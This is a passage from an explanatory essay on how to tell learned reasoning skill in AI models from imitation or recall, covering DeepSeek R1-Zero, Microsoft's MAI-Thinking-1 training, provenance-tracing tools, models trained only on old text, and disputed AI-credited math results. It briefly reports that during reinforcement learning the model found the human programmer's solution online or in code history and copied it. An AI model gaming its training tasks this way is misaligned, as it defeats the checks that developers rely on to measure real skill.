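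The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as its AIME score rose about fivefold and it began to re-examine its steps. It also had faults that nobody would have put in a teaching example, such as switching between English and Chinese partway through an answer.

DeepSeek removed less of the teacher than DeepMind did, because its base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from the same base model before any reinforcement learning and found that some already contained self-checking and phrases such as "wait". They also showed that the growing length of responses was partly an artefact of DeepSeek's training formula, which divided each attempt's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer got a smaller penalty per token than a short one. When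 they dropped this division in their own experiments, wrong answers did not grow as much longer, and accuracy did not fall.

These findings are relevant to the pass@k dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable. They are weaker evidence against the claim that R1-Zero needed no teacher in post-training. If the base model already checked its work sometimes, it had learned to do so from its pretraining text, and reinforcement learning made the habit common without example traces.

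The harder objection is that the web pages in that pretraining text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek has admitted. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, together with the reviewers' questions and the company's replies. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and that the company had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs to the last phase of pretraining.

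If the reply is true, it rules out deliberate distillation but not indirect learning. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cut-off. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September and showed users only summaries of its reasoning traces, so the OpenAI text in DeepSeek's corpus must have been mostly ordinary chatbot answers. They could have taught the base model facts and ways of setting out a solution, but they are a poor source of long traces with false starts and corrections. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training a student model on polished solutions alone made it worse.

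DeepSeek also ran its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model outperformed Alibaba's instruction-following version and GPT-4o on competition mathematics. This is better evidence than DeepSeek's assurance to reviewers, because readers don't have to take DeepSeek's word for when Alibaba released its model.

Outsiders still cannot inspect R1's training run. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s news team that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other groups' replications suggested the recipe worked without them. But many of those replications started from Qwen2.5 models, whose pretraining data included mathematics and code that Alibaba had generated with earlier Qwen models. These replications show that a developer can do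 without example traces in post-training, but not whether it can do without AI-written text in pretraining.

### Filtering AI-written text out of pretraining

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a reasoning model that the company built without distilling any other developer's model. The model's first design principle is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

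Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and other documents, none of it generated by the developers with a language model. What the company calls mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection. To limit AI-written text from the web, the developers scored pages with their own detector, reviewed the results by hand, and excluded sites with a lot of it. They also excluded Hugging Face's site, where many researchers publish datasets of reasoning traces.

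Reinforcement learning then began from a checkpoint that, according to Microsoft AI, had no prior exposure to reasoning traces. The first prompt template came from DeepSeek's R1 paper. Training used a variant of DeepSeek's algorithm that weights every token equally regardless of response length, which avoids the bias Liu and colleagues found.

The choice of problems explains how the model could improve without a teacher. The model first attempted each problem 16 times, and the program dropped the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the attempts succeeded. For the rest, the program collected 128 attempts and kept only problems with a success rate of at least 10% (13 successes) and at most 80%. A problem the model solved 1% of the time would have less than one chance in 100 million of reaching 13 successes. So the model trained almost entirely on problems it could already solve fairly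 often, and harder ones became usable as it improved. This shows a way to reach a high level of ability without example traces, but each step built on something the model could already do.

The model did imitate its own predecessors. When an early training run collapsed, or when the developers improved the base model, they collected about a million reasoning traces from the previous run, fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. Traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the final one alone, perhaps because they were more varied.

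The developers trained three specialists this way: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for software engineering and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. They merged the specialists by fine-tuning a single model on traces from all three, then finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. This is self-distillation, which is consistent with the claim that no outside model served as teacher. However, "no prior exposure to reasoning traces" describes only the start of the process, because some later checkpoints had been trained on such traces.

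### What Microsoft did not remove

The training data still contained human reasoning, and the developers deliberately increased the model's exposure to it. In mid-training they raised the share of science and mathematics to 35%, and for this part they filtered documents, mainly PDFs, to favour those with structured reasoning over simple statements of fact. They also commissioned worked solutions to advanced problems and favoured training mixtures that made a model better at predicting them, though the model did not train on the solutions themselves. Microsoft AI describes the aim as learning from human knowledge instead of imitating other AI models, so none of this contradicts its claim, but the model provides no evidence about whether AI can learn to reason without human examples.

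In the reinforcement learning stage, human work mostly supplied the answer keys. The developers extracted more than 5 million problems with answers from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and purchased collections. For software engineering, they turned real changes to public code into exercises and used the original programmers' tests to check the model's solutions. The model sometimes found a way to copy here too, since it could search the internet for the human programmer's solution or find it in the history stored with the code. To remove the teacher, the developers therefore also had to restrict internet access and delete the later history, so that the model could not find these solutions during training.

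AI-written text probably remained as well. The web pages run up to September 2025, a year after o1 and eight months after DeepSeek released R1, whose traces anyone could read and repost. Excluding whole sites misses AI-written pages on mostly human-written sites, and Microsoft AI gives no error rate for its detector. More than half of the pretraining tokens were code, mostly from public repositories collected up to June 2025, by which time many programmers were using AI assistants. In describing how it cleaned the code, the company mentions files generated by build tools, but no filter for code written by AI assistants.

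Even a small leak of reasoning traces into the pretraining data could matter. Muennighoff and colleagues sharply raised a model's AIME score by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 traces. If each trace had 10,000 tokens, a thousand of them would make up one three-millionth of a 30-trillion-token corpus, and no filter could plausibly guarantee catching so small a share. Traces scattered through pretraining would surely have less effect than the same traces used for fine-tuning. Still, Gandhi and colleagues found that continued pretraining on text that shows the right reasoning habits changed how much a model later gained from reinforcement learning.

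The examples Microsoft AI published from different stages of training do not settle whether this happened. In one, a weak version of the model guesses at the answer to an AIME problem, while a stronger version derives each candidate and checks it, as we would expect from learning by trial and error. But the weak version already writes "Wait" and "Let's verify", which it could have picked up from human discussions, leaked traces or early reinforcement learning.

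The developers also used other models to select the data. Small Qwen3 models from Alibaba detected near-duplicate documents, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, judged the quality of web pages about code. Where a language model edited a page, it could only keep or delete passages, so it added no text. But selection alone can affect ability, as it did with Muennighoff and colleagues' thousand traces.

In the reinforcement learning stage, language models wrote some of the material. They rewrote problem statements, created bugs for the model being trained to fix, and generated more than 130,000 tasks for practising with software tools. Microsoft AI does not name these language models. The model being trained did not learn to reproduce the tasks, so this is not distillation in the usual sense, but other models still shaped what it practised.

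AI judges had a more direct influence, because they supplied part of the reward. Microsoft AI says one source of reward was a version of its own base model that it had trained on human preferences, but it does not name the separate AI judges used in training. It names only the judges that graded the finished model on benchmarks: GPT-5-mini for science and mathematics, GPT-5.4 for some other tests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for one test of long conversations.

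How much the model could have learned from the unnamed judges depends on the task. In mathematics, a judge that checks whether an answer matches the key provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and that information comes from the key. A judge of tone or helpfulness has no key, so the model learns to satisfy the judge's preferences. If those judges came from another company, the model could have picked up some of that company's style, but this would not explain its mathematics scores.

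### How good the result was

Microsoft AI reports that its model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding software engineering test, the model solved 52.8% of the tasks, close to the 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. It compares less favorably with the leading open Chinese models of the time. A dash means the developer published no score.

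| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.5 | 96.4 | — | 95.3 |
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 84.9 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 82.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 52.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 46.0 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 |

The models also differ in size, data and amount of training, so the gaps do not measure what Microsoft lost by doing without a teacher. The gap is largest on Terminal-Bench, and Microsoft AI points out that it had no training tasks aimed at that kind of work. Targeted examples can make a big difference. On a test of finding and copying passages in very long documents, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60%, against a best published result of 95%. Training on a thousand artificial examples in the test's format raised a much smaller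 Microsoft model's score above 90%.

The base model allows a more direct comparison because it had no post-training. On four sets of held-out text, it predicted the next token better than the base models of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and slightly worse than the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. Human experts wrote the solutions in some of these sets, which may favour a model trained mainly on human writing. Even so, leaving out synthetic text did not produce an obviously weak base model.

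Microsoft AI's announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), argues that learning without a teacher is better. It says that an imitator is tied to its teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations. The company published no experiment to support this, such as a comparison with a version of the model trained first on a teacher's outputs and then with the same reinforcement learning.

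In Dong and colleagues' smaller comparison, fine-tuning on a teacher's responses hurt the student in the end, as Microsoft's principle predicts, but on-policy distillation helped it. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to favour the principle, since it sells the model to businesses partly by promoting its data as clean and traceable.

All the claims about what went into MAI-Thinking-1 come from Microsoft, its developer. The company does not disclose all its datasets or suppliers, and nobody appears to have published an outside audit of the training data. Raters from the data company Surge AI compared the model's answers with those of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on 1,276 tasks, and preferred Microsoft's model 49% of the time and Anthropic's 45%. Microsoft commissioned this evaluation, which measured the quality of the answers, not where the ability came from. The model has been in public preview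 since August 2026, so outsiders can now check its scores, but that access does not let them check how Microsoft filtered the training data.

A cleaner test would use only pretraining text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Very little of that text would be AI-written, and none of it could contain reasoning traces from modern models. The developer would lose several years of newer text and code, which would make a poor result hard to interpret. But if the model did well, a hidden teacher would be an unlikely explanation.

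### What a successful removal proves

If a model reaches an ability without a given source, that source is not necessary for the ability. So if Microsoft's account is accurate, a developer in 2026 can score above 90% on AIME without training on another company's reasoning traces. The result does not show whether a developer could have matched the best scores on Terminal-Bench without a teacher, because Microsoft's model did not reach them. It also does not show that a teacher would have been useless to Microsoft, because the company did not train the same model with one.

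When another laboratory is accused of distillation, the result of removing the teacher is relevant only to the strongest claim, that the laboratory's model could not have reached its performance without the teacher's outputs. Even if the model didn't need those outputs, the laboratory may still have trained on them and benefited.

A public demonstration of how to train a strong model without copying, such as R1-Zero, makes high scores weaker evidence that a particular laboratory copied, even when it provides no information about that laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a laboratory is equally likely to have copied or not, and that a copier would reach some level of performance 90% of the time. If a laboratory working alone would have only a 5% chance of reaching that level, reaching it raises the probability of copying from 50% to 95%. After the demonstration,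 a laboratory working alone might have a 60% chance, and the same performance would then raise the probability of copying only from 50% to 60%.

The second laboratory also needs enough hardware to train the same way, without a teacher. Microsoft pretrained its model on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, and its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 of the newer GB300s. A laboratory with a tenth of that hardware might have needed a teacher to reach the same scores by the same date.

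A failed attempt to train a model without a teacher proves even less, because the failure may have another cause. Early in Microsoft's project, tiny numerical differences between the software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained on them could build up until a training run collapsed. If Microsoft had stopped there, it might have mistaken this software problem for evidence that a model cannot learn to reason at this level without a teacher.

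## How can learned skill be told from recall of the training data?

Even a model trained without a teacher learns from a large part of what people have published. When it solves a problem, it may be recalling a published solution or applying a method it learned from solutions to other problems, and the answer can look the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers change the test, search the training data for sources, control what goes into the training data, or train a model on text too old to contain the answer.

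### Changing the test

If a model has memorised the answer to a problem, it should fail when someone changes the problem so that the memorised answer is wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the usual assumptions behind familiar tasks, such as by asking for addition in base 9, where 36 + 47 is 84 instead of 83. The models did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though they still solved some of them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) made smaller changes to school arithmetic problems. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

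A model may score lower on an altered test because the change makes the problem harder or less familiar, so a lower score does not prove memorisation. People who learned arithmetic in base 10 also make more mistakes in base 9. One way to check is to give the altered test to a model that cannot have memorised the original. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *A Language Model from 1913* to study the effect of writing style. They took the questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Claude then rewrote many of these questions in the prose and setting of an earlier century. The last three models in the table were trained only on old text.

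| Model | Original wording (% correct) | Rewritten (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Talkie-1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

Memorisation of the test may explain part of Qwen's 12-point drop, but this comparison cannot show how much. GPT-2 XL also dropped, by 7 points, even though OpenAI collected its training text before HellaSwag existed. The models trained on old text improved or stayed about level, so the rewritten questions were not harder in general. Each model apparently did better in the kind of English it had read.

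Problems written after a model's training ended avoid this difficulty because nobody has to alter them. The web pages used to train Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 could have included solutions to AIME 2025 but not to AIME 2026, and the model scored only 2.5 points lower on the later test. That is less than one problem out of 30, which suggests that recalling published solutions contributed little to the 2025 score. However, the 2026 problems may have been easier, and Microsoft also took reinforcement learning problems from competition archives, possibly after collecting the web pages.

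Using a problem published after the training data was collected ensures only that the model hasn't seen that exact problem. Competition problems often resemble earlier ones, so a model may solve a new one by applying a remembered method to different numbers. Sun and colleagues went further by inventing a programming language for their puzzles, but tests like that take a lot of work to create and lose their value once solutions circulate online.

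When the training data is secret and the test material is old, researchers can test the model's memory directly. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built a benchmark from books, letters and other texts, mostly obscure, to test how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. They took 60 passages from 16 of the books, removed a name that nobody could have worked out from the context, and asked four modern models to supply it. All 240 attempts failed. By the formula that Cai and colleagues used for repeated failures, the success rate was probably below 1.3%. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized those books word for word, but they may still have been trained on the books and learned from them without retaining the names.

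### Searching for the words

A few developers publish all their training data, so anyone can look for a model's sources. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the data in real time. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because its developers sorted the data in advance. They took the text that begins at every position in the collection and put these pieces in alphabetical order. To find the longest match for the text starting at some point in the model's response, the tool looks up where that text would belong in the sorted list. The longest match must be one of the two entries next to that place. The tool repeats this from every position in the response, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows up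 to ten documents for each. A typical response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024 about a lottery in which players choose four numbers out of ten. The tool found one line of the solution word for word in the post-training data:

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

This line is much less revealing than it looks, because it is a standard calculation that many textbooks could contain. The problem asks for the chance of winning the grand prize given that the player has won a prize, and the 210 cancels out of that answer. The harder part is counting the ways to win a prize, and a match for the line above doesn't show how the model learned to do that. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the documents as causes of the response.

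Exact matching also misses copying in other words. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers looked for the sources of computer code after changing the names of its variables. Each changed name breaks a long match into shorter ones that many unrelated programs share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing tool. (The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true source, so a source listed second counted as half.)

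The position of a match can be misleading too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the tokens that did, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. But the reasoning takes many sentences and the decision only a few words, so most of the matches would be in the reasoning even if the model copied both at the same rate. The percentages therefore don't show that the model copied its reasoning but not its decision.

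### Estimating what a document contributed

Measuring exactly what one document contributed to a model would require retraining the model without it, which would take far too much compute to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over all documents. Now give one document, $x$, a little extra weight. Its loss $L(x, \theta)$ pulls the parameters in some direction, while the other documents resist. If $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some answer, the document's influence on that answer is approximately

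$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta^*)$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla L$, measures how the document's loss changes with each parameter. The matrix $H$ measures how steeply the total loss rises when the parameters move, so multiplying by its inverse gives how the parameters would move once the loss on the other documents is taken into account. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ converts that movement into a change in the answer's probability.

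For example, suppose each document is a number, and a model with one parameter has to find the value that minimizes the average of half the squared distance to each document. For the documents 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the best value is the average, 5. Here $H = 1$, and if $f$ is the model's value, a document's influence is its distance above the average, which is 5 for the last document. Removing that document takes away a weight of one fifth, so the formula predicts that the value will fall by 1, to 4. It actually falls to 3.75. The estimate is close even though the document is an outlier and one of only five.

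In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how 5 million pretraining documents influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

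The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents that ranked outside the top 500.

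The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions tended to show a method. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in code, ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. This pattern was mostly absent among the factual questions.

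On this evidence, the models learned how to calculate a slope and applied the method to new numbers. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could instead have drawn on documents with the exact answers, elsewhere in the pretraining data than the 5 million documents sampled. They consider this unlikely for such simple sums, partly because the documents they did find were so clearly relevant. Their method also relied on several approximations, such as ignoring part of the network and all of the fine-tuning data.

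Individual documents had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, but the model may have depended just as much on its training data for mathematics. If a thousand documents teach the same method, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though removing all of them might destroy the ability.

### Controlling what the model reads

Researchers who write the training data themselves know exactly what the model has seen. Abreu and colleagues did this with their fictional people and places, so their model could not have learned any of the answers elsewhere. But a small model trained on an invented world is less realistic, so it shows what training can produce but not how a large commercial model reached a particular answer.

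Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, used real scientific data and varied the proportion of monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training set. Statisticians have long used such counts to estimate how much a sample leaves out. If each of 100 documents states one fact, and 30 of those facts appear in no other document, the next document has about a 30% chance of stating a new fact.

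Earlier theory had used monofacts to explain why models make things up. If a model's probabilities match how often things are true, it will produce unseen statements about as often as new facts would turn up, and most unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries are unseen statements too. They add a set of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the training data. If $\hat\mu$ is the monofact rate and $\rho$ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the plausible set, then the expected share of its statements that are discoveries, $D$, satisfies

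$$\alpha (1-\rho)\, \hat\mu \;\lesssim\; D \;\lesssim\; \beta \hat\mu$$

This leaves out the terms for imperfect calibration and limited data. Suppose the monofact rate is 30%, half of the unseen statements are plausible, and 10 to 20% of those are true. Then between 1.5% and 3% of the model's statements would be discoveries, and the plausible candidates would include at least four false statements for every true one.

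In the experiments, language models learned to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, or changes to DNA sequences that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted only if it exactly matched a test answer from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more monofacts found more of these answers, in both fields and with two model families. The variety of the training data did not explain the result. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

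This controls only part of the models' training data, because the researchers started with models that other organisations had already pretrained. The theory also assumes that the training data contains no false statements, which is untrue of the web. But it explains why a correct answer absent from the training data does not by itself demonstrate skill. A model that makes many guesses will sometimes be right, so anyone claiming skill also has to report how many wrong answers the model gave along with the right one.

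### Models that have read only old text

A model trained on nothing written after a certain year cannot recall later discoveries, so researchers can use it to test invention on questions whose answers are now known. Several groups have trained such models on old books, newspapers and journals. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. TypewriterLM, by Luo and colleagues, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text, with a cutoff of 1913. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters.

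This approach depends on keeping later text out of the training data, but old collections contain a lot of it. Modern editors add introductions and footnotes, and libraries file later issues of a journal under the year it began. Because of such a date, TypewriterLM learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie-1930 also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to the developer's notes on *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a specialised version of GPT-1900, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900.

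To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. One of their tests measures the surprise of each event's description in bits per byte, which is $-\log_2 p$ divided by the description's length in bytes, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. For the models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around the cutoff, while for a modern Llama model it stayed roughly flat.

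In another test, they asked each model to explain an event and give its year. They used 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could identify correctly, and Gemini also judged the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information not given in the question, while the relaxed standard did not require the year. The table shows the percentage of events recalled by versions of the models that can answer questions.

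| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The low recall figures for events after the cutoff may understate leakage, because the models also fail to recall most events from before it. By the relaxed standard, TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of those earlier events. If it recalls leaked events equally well, its 0.6% recall of later events suggests that about 3% of them leaked into its training data. The same calculation gives 1.7% for Talkie-1930 and 1.5% for GPT-1900. These estimates are rough, because a lucky guess can meet the relaxed standard, and an event mentioned in only a few documents is harder to recall than one described in hundreds.

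A test of surprise can miss later text that has leaked into the training data. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on classical Chinese texts intended to date from before 1840. Relative to a modern model's, its surprise was 38% higher for later events than for events up to 1820. But the increase began in the 1820s, because the court records in the training data end in 1820. A search of the training data then found at least four whole books from after 1840 and 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924, none of which the tests on the model had revealed. Such tests can therefore show that a model was trained on little text about a period, but they can't rule out that it was trained on some.

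Later knowledge can also enter through post-training. Talkie-1930's developers used Claude to grade its responses and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version picked up the modern habit of answering in lists. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only example answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of common function words. This was safer, but TypewriterLM is also much worse at recalling what it read. Talkie-1930 recalled 2.9% of earlier events by the strict standard before post-training and 34.5% afterwards. Post-training probably brought out knowledge the model already had, although the conversations with Claude could have added some.

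### Can they make later discoveries?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues propose similar tests with inventions from after 1930, such as the helicopter and the photocopier, but have not reported any such rediscovery.

The developer of GPT-1900 has tried something easier. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained by reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for certain observations, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on the developer's own evaluation. Even a high score would be weak evidence of discovery, because scientists had observed both effects before 1900 and the developer chose them knowing that they had overturned the old physics. The model did not have to identify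 which of the many puzzles of its time mattered. Its training also started from a 22-billion-token base model, apparently the one whose training data include some later text.

Programming gives a cleaner test for models trained on text from before 1931, because that text contains no Python. Levine and colleagues showed their models a few example programs, then gave them new programming problems with 100 attempts at each. The models solved some, and larger ones solved more, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie-1930 wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

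The developers take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that makes small random edits could also find the correct one in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often Talkie-1930 made this change compared with useless ones. People have used this kind of cipher since Roman times, so the idea was also available to the model, which at most applied it in an unfamiliar notation.

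### Why a small model's failure proves little

These results don't show that language models cannot invent things. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has about 77 times as many parameters as Talkie-1930 and learned from over 100 times as much text. The old text is also in worse condition. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. TypewriterLM got 27.9% right on a set of difficult school science questions, most with four possible answers, which is barely better than guessing. A model that cannot answer such questions would fail to discover relativity even if a more capable model trained on old text could.

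Models may also start to succeed at long derivations quite suddenly as they get larger, because small gains in reliability at each step multiply across the derivation. The same can happen during reinforcement learning. A series of increasingly large models could therefore fail almost every time until one is large enough to succeed often.

A model's written answers may also understate what it has learned. When Underwood and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answers in their benchmark, Talkie-1930 did better than much larger modern models with public parameters. On questions that asked for a missing phrase or sentence, its base model gave the right answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. When the models had to write their own answers, Talkie-1930 did far worse than commercial models.

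A success would be much more informative than a failure, if the developers had ruled out leakage. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than current ones, and the supply of old text is limited.

### From copying to combining

Researchers can use these methods to distinguish several things that people call imitation. A model may copy a passage, reuse a method on new material, or combine methods that nobody had put together for that purpose. These differ in degree, and each has different consequences.

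| What the model does | If the numbers change | If no single known method solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a passage | Fails | Fails |
| Reuses a method | Succeeds | Fails |
| Combines methods | Succeeds | Sometimes succeeds |

A model has to copy facts such as the year a library opened, in some sense, because no method would produce them. The Cohere models' slope calculations are the best-documented case of reusing a method. Abreu and colleagues' two-step questions required the model to combine things it had learned in a simple way, although it had been trained on other questions of the same form. Talkie-1930's decoding program is somewhere between copying and reuse.

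The output alone is not enough to place it on this scale. Two models could write the same proof, one by copying it from its training data and the other by combining several methods. The placement also depends on what counts as one method. If a textbook presents two steps together as a standard technique, a model that learned them from it and uses both is reusing one method, while a model that had only seen the steps separately would be combining two.

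The word "imitation" is informative when a model copies an answer, because it implies that the model will fail if the details change and that someone else deserves the credit. It is still somewhat informative when the model reuses a method, since a person devised the method and the model may be helpless without one. It explains very little when the model combines methods. Mathematicians also build proofs from techniques they learned from others, so the familiarity of every step does not distinguish the model from them. It also doesn't help predict which combinations the model will find. That requires knowing how many steps the model can put together, how different they can be from anything in its training data, and how many attempts fail for each success.

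## When is a discovery made with a model the model's own?

When a company announces a discovery by its model, it usually means that nobody had found the result before and that the model found it without being given the answer. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, if a model finishes a new proof after a user supplies the decisive idea, the result is new, but part of the discovery belongs to the user.

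### Open problems with published answers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website listing them and marking which are open. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

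The only evidence that the solutions were new was one word on a website. Still, the phrase "found solutions" was literally true, and finding those papers was useful because the literature on such problems is scattered and uses inconsistent terminology.

A harder case followed in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results by Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts but that the model had generated the mathematical arguments, and that none of the problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* said that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls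 can be packed in spaces of very high dimension. Its proof depended on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. The other result showed that at least one group (a set of mathematical objects that combine in an organised way) cannot be approximated by simpler groups in a particular sense. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

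Miller called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper. He blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI corrected the announcement. Neither critic said the theorems were already known, so the results still appear to be new. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the group theory result "creative and at the same time elementary".

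The group theory proof is therefore a good example of a model combining methods. The packing proof is harder to classify, because Astra could have recalled Miller's argument or rederived it. Either way, Miller should have been cited, as he would have been if a human mathematician had rederived his argument.

### What a formal proof settles

OpenAI published the August results with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a theorem and its proof are written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that readers therefore don't have to trust the model, but that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem.

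A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, but it is no evidence that the proof is original, because Lean's kernel does not compare proofs with the literature. If someone translates a proof from a fifty-year-old journal into Lean, the translation will pass just as an original proof would.

It can also be unclear which proof the check applies to. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, an expert who read the paper to find out where its ideas came from would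 be studying a different proof from the one in the Lean code.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

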